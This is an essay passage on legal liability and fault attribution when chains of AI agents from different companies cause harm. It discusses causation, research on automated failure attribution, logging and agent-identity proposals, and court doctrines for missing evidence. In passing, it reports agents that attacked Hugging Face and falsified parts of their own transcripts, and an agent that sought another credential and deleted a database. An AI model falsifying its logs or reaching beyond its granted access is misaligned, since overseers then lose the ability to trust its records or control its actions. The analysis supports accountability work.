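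If testing the parts isn't enough, the whole system can be tested. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together in a controlled environment, arranged as they are in actual use, for long enough for problems to develop. The number of possible combinations can make this expensive, for example when a coordinator chooses among many agents.

If tests of the parts predict the harm, the suppliers could have foreseen it. If only tests of the whole system predict it, the assembler should have known, provided it could afford to run them. If affordable tests of the whole system still miss serious kinds of harm, victims will often recover nothing under negligence law, and the case for strict liability becomes much stronger.

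## Whether the harm can be traced to one part

A victim seeking compensation from a company normally has to show that the company's own conduct helped cause the harm, even if the company could have foreseen it. In a composite system, the evidence may be scattered across several companies' computers or may not exist.

The views on accountability require very different amounts of this evidence. If each company owes only its own share of a loss, someone must work out what each one contributed. Under joint liability, that can wait until the victim has been paid, although the victim must still prove that a defendant's fault contributed to the loss. A compensation fund may need only proof that the harm came from the kind of system it covers. Vicarious liability also avoids most of the problem, because it depends on whose agent did the damage, not on which part of the agent went wrong. The case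 for rules that don't require tracing grows stronger as harm becomes harder to trace to one part.

### Causing a harm and being at fault for it

Srinivasan imagines an agent from Company X that hands work to an agent from Company Y, which calls one from Company Z. Suppose Dana uses such a chain to recover the $180 a shop owes her. On Monday, X's agent searches her inbox and correctly reports that no refund has arrived yet. Y's agent turns this into a complaint that the shop has refused to pay. The shop refunds Dana on Tuesday, but on Wednesday Z's agent files the complaint with her card company. The card company asks the shop first when a refund is late, but returns the money at once when a shop has refused to pay. It therefore returns Dana's money without asking, and the shop loses a second $180.

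Under the usual test of causation, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened "but for" it. Nobody would have filed the complaint if any one of the three agents had been missing, so all three were causes of the loss. Dana's internet connection was also a cause by this test. The test does not determine fault, and X's agent was a cause even though it did its job properly.

In a negligence case, the court asks what would have happened if the company had been careful, not what would have happened without its product. If Y had tested its agent properly, the complaint would have described the refund as late, and the card company would have asked the shop about it, so Y's carelessness caused the loss. If Y's agent also misspelled the shop's name, Y was careless there too, but it owes nothing for that mistake because the correct spelling would not have changed the outcome.

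Now suppose Z had advertised that its agent checks for a payment before filing, and the agent didn't check. Either Y or Z could have prevented the shop's entire loss by being careful, so no experiment could show that Y caused 60% of it and Z caused 40%. American courts divide such a loss by comparing how each party behaved, including what it knew about the risk, and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. Better records would help with this comparison, but the percentages would still be a judgment about blame.

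Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues for a simpler rule, the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it. A scaffold can refuse a model's suggestion, so it is responsible for acting on a bad one, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. Burgess thinks the principle is needed partly because nobody may be able to trace a decision to any particular human.

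Courts could apply this rule without finding the original error. It seems fair to Z, which could have checked Dana's inbox and had promised to do so. It would be much less fair if Z's agent had no access to the inbox and had to rely on what Y's agent told it. The rule would also give Y little reason to fix an agent that makes false statements.

### How well software can find the mistake

Researchers have begun to automate the search for the agent and step at fault, mainly to help developers debug their systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

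Their definition of a "decisive error" is a version of the but-for test. Take a failed run τ in which agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Correct that mistake, leave everything before it unchanged, and adjust the later steps so that they follow correctly. Call the new run τ′, and let *F* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is decisive if:

*F*(τ) = 1 and *F*(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

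Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find these errors. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and only 14.2% for naming the right step.

Methods from 2026 do much better on the same logs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces how a suspicious step affected the rest of the run. In one log, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It had a correct table but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the system answered five instead of six. *DeFA* traced the failure to the comparison, as the experts had, rather than to the earlier search or the final answer. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) instead starts from the final result and works backward through the handoffs that led to it.

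*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) takes the approach closest to the legal question. It examines selected handoffs and checks whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on, or repaired one. In Dana's chain, a perfect version of this method would show that Y's agent introduced the false statement and Z's agent passed it on.

| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
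| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, best results | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,228 logs, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,140 much longer logs | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Guo and colleagues' average is a little inflated because researchers had planted the errors in three of the five sets. On the two sets with natural errors, their method found the right step 54% and 31% of the time.

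The long logs, from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), are probably a better guide to an assistant that runs for weeks. In those logs, the decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. Luo and colleagues gave their method the correct answers to the tasks in the shorter logs but not the long ones, which may explain some of the drop. They also tried Claude Sonnet 5.5 only on the shorter logs, so a stronger model might do better on the long ones.

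The 72% figure is an average, so a court can learn little from it about how strong the evidence is in a particular case, even though civil courts usually need to find only that something is more likely than not. If 100 victims each sued the maker of the agent that the most accurate method identified, about 28 would sue the wrong company. These tools are already useful for deciding where to look, but a court would need further evidence.

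### Why a log may not settle the question

Some of these errors may be due to the task rather than the software, because experts also find it difficult. The three experts who worked with Zhang and colleagues spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that every failure has a single cause. Three experts independently marked every step in 289 logs, and they disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst thinks an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code.

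Researchers also use different rules for deciding which agent to blame. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest decisive error, which in Dana's chain is the false statement by Y's agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the error and didn't, so they would pick Z's agent. A court can find both companies at fault, so it doesn't have to choose between these rules. But an expert witness who relied on one of these tools might give a jury a single name without explaining that a different rule would have produced another.

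More fundamentally, investigators can't tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a log. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should restore the system to a saved state, change one thing in the history the agent sees, and run it again. If Y's agent receives a clearer report from X's agent and still writes that the shop refused to pay, the original wording probably wasn't the cause.

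Reruns can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed with one another. But at the higher of two failure rates, the copies behaved differently from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved states left out the system's position in a sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences. An investigator could therefore get the same result from five reruns of an accident and still be wrong about what happened.

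Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's own servers. Investigators would then have to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. If the complaint was false in 80 of 100 runs with the original report and in 10 of 100 with a clearer one, that would be good evidence that the report's wording mattered.

These studies also don't show how to divide blame between a model and the other components an agent relies on, which is the question that matters most in a case like PocketOS. They mostly identify which agent within one system was at fault, and many of the systems that Zhang and colleagues studied used the same model for every agent. PocketOS involved only one agent, and everybody knew which command had deleted the database. The dispute was about how much the model, the scaffold, the token and Railway's interface were each to blame.

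An investigator could look for the source of the harm by swapping parts. If several companies' models all looked for another credential when they ran inside Cursor's scaffold, the scaffold's instructions or permissions would be the more likely cause. If only one model did so, and it did the same inside other scaffolds, the model would be the more likely cause. This test is fairly simple, but it requires access to the scaffold's settings and the version of the model that was running at the time.

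### What outsiders can find out

Before a lawsuit, a victim has to rely mostly on what companies publish, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows how little that is. Its researchers chose 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates, all available to the public by the end of 2025. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent from public sources such as documentation and demos, and a colleague checked every entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

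Most of the agents relied on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the model inside it. The AI Agent Index website describes the result of layering agents on models as "accountability fragmentation", because no single company is clearly responsible.

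These figures measure disclosure, so they don't prove the companies skipped the tests. A court can order a company to hand over results it never published. But the victim has to decide whom to sue before that happens, and a company that tested its agent privately has little reason to help.

The dependence on three model families could make harm a little easier to trace. If the same model misbehaves in the same way in a dozen products, the problem is less likely to come from the products' makers. But each maker sees only its own incidents, so somebody would have to collect them.

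Users may not have much of a record either. Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions, and six showed only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit.

### What it took to reconstruct one attack

Even a nearly complete record can take a lot of work to understand. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

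OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days. They returned once to run more experiments and clarify how OpenAI had put together the data, and again because the data had been incomplete. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing from the data at the end. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

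The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. METR saw only small-scale falsification, but even that means investigators can't simply trust a log that an agent could alter.

This case was easy in one way, because a single company ran all the agents, held the records and gave the researchers access. The shop that lost $180 could not expect a similar investigation, and even a car rental firm with a good lawyer would struggle to pay for one.

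In the MJ Rathbun case, no company held the whole record, because the deployer had switched between several companies' models. Investigators would have to get logs from each company and match them with the activity on GitHub. They would also need the files on the deployer's machine, which might show who had changed SOUL.md and when.

### Recording handoffs and identifying agents

Srinivasan made three proposals in June 2026 to prevent such gaps:

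- Every time one agent hands work to another, the system should record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.
- Each agent should have a standard, verifiable identity that connects it to its developer.
- Legislatures should decide in advance how to allocate liability when agents from different companies combine without a person choosing the combination.

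Besides the presumption against a coordinator's developer, her options for allocating liability are joint liability and shares based on fault.

There is good evidence that logs should include the instructions agents receive. Chen and colleagues tested an attribution method on 220 failures with full records, including everything each agent had received. It identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly what the agents had written, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. They also estimate that for at least 21% of the logs collected by Zhang and colleagues, nobody could reliably identify the source of the failure from the outputs alone.

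In Dana's chain, a handoff log would show that Y's agent introduced the error when it received "no refund as of Monday" and wrote that the shop had refused to pay. Whether Z should have checked would still depend on what Z had promised and what a careful company would do. The log would also have to be protected from tampering by the agents. For example, the sender and the receiver could each keep a copy, so that a change to one would not match the other.

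Some of the technical groundwork exists. NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity one of its main research priorities. It also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decisions in a common format. When Srinivasan wrote, no law required companies to use any of this.

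At the end of 2025, most agents were also hard to identify from outside. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their source. Seven agents published stable technical identifiers, and six presented themselves as ordinary web browsers.

A verified identity would have shown the shop which company's agent had filed the dispute. It might have helped Shambaugh less, because he needed to find the deployer, and an identity that listed only the developer would not have let him do that.

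### Privacy, cost and self-hosted systems

A log of every instruction would contain a lot of private information. Dana's would include her emails, purchases and perhaps card details, and the shop's would include information about other customers. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* treats switching between model companies as a benefit because it prevents any one company from having a complete record of what a person does online. MJ Rathbun's deployer used the same method to avoid scrutiny, and a technical rule can't easily distinguish the two motives.

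The law could reduce this conflict by having X, Y and Z each keep their own part of the records for a limited time and release it only under a court order. They could also exchange a short digital fingerprint of each message, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents. Gathering the records would be slower than with one central log, but a thief would have to break into all three companies to get everything.

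Storage should not cost much. If a company's agents make a million handoffs a day and each record takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of records comes to 7.3 terabytes, which would cost $146 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Protecting the records and responding to requests for them would cost more, especially for a small supplier. Automated analysis can also be cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 to run on all 1,228 logs, although most of those were far shorter and simpler than the record of the Hugging Face attack.

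Self-hosted systems are a harder problem, even when they keep logs. OpenClaw automatically logs its activity in plain text on the user's own device, where the user can edit or delete the logs. A logging requirement would therefore work only if the deployer cooperated. An honest user like Dana could show the shop what had happened, but someone who wanted to hide an attack could erase the file.

The companies that supply the models may still have records of what they received, but only for their own part of the work. If the deployer runs a downloaded model, the supplier has no such records. Requiring the scaffold's developers to make logs impossible to delete would not help much, since anyone can change open-source software. It would also take away people's control over their own private files.

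### What courts can do without records

Courts dealt with missing evidence long before AI. They sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, if such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and the defendant was probably responsible. This works best against a single defendant, but in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) the California Supreme Court applied it to a group. A patient had woken from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and because he had been unconscious, he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court made all of them explain what they had done.

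Like the patient, the victim of a composite system could not see how the harm happened. The doctors and nurses had looked after the patient, so they could be expected to know something about what had happened to him. But Company Y may know as little about Z's agent as the shop does, so it often could not explain the whole chain even if required to.

Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove he had not caused the injury, and held both liable when neither could.

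Under the modern version of this rule, the victim generally has to sue everyone who might have caused the harm and prove that each of them was careless. The rule would help the shop if Y and Z had both released untested agents and nobody could tell which agent had made the false statement. The shop is more likely to have trouble showing which company was careless, and the rule would not help with that. X would not be liable in either case, because it did nothing wrong.

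Dividing the loss by market share is less promising. The same court allowed this in 1980 for manufacturers of DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, because many of them could not find out which company had made the pills. Language models vary more than those pills, which were essentially identical. One company's model might refuse to write an attack on Shambaugh that another's would write readily, so market share is a poor guide to which company caused the harm.

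A court may also hold missing records against the party that should have kept them, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In US federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable, but only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can only take milder steps to repair the damage to the other side's case. The duty to preserve records usually begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and it covers only records that exist. This rule can therefore leave a company that never logged its handoffs better off than one that kept logs and then lost them.

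A law requiring logs would change this, as the Future of Life Institute's product bill would for frontier developers. A legislature could go further and require any company that failed to log a handoff it was required to log to prove that the error was not its own. If Y had kept its records and Z had not, Z would have to provide the missing evidence or pay.

This seems fairer than shifting the burden to everyone in the chain, because it falls on a company that could easily have preserved the evidence. It should probably not apply to private users like Dana, who may not know there was a handoff to record. Companies would also have a reason to avoid passing work to agents that keep no records, since their own logs might not be enough to show where an error began.
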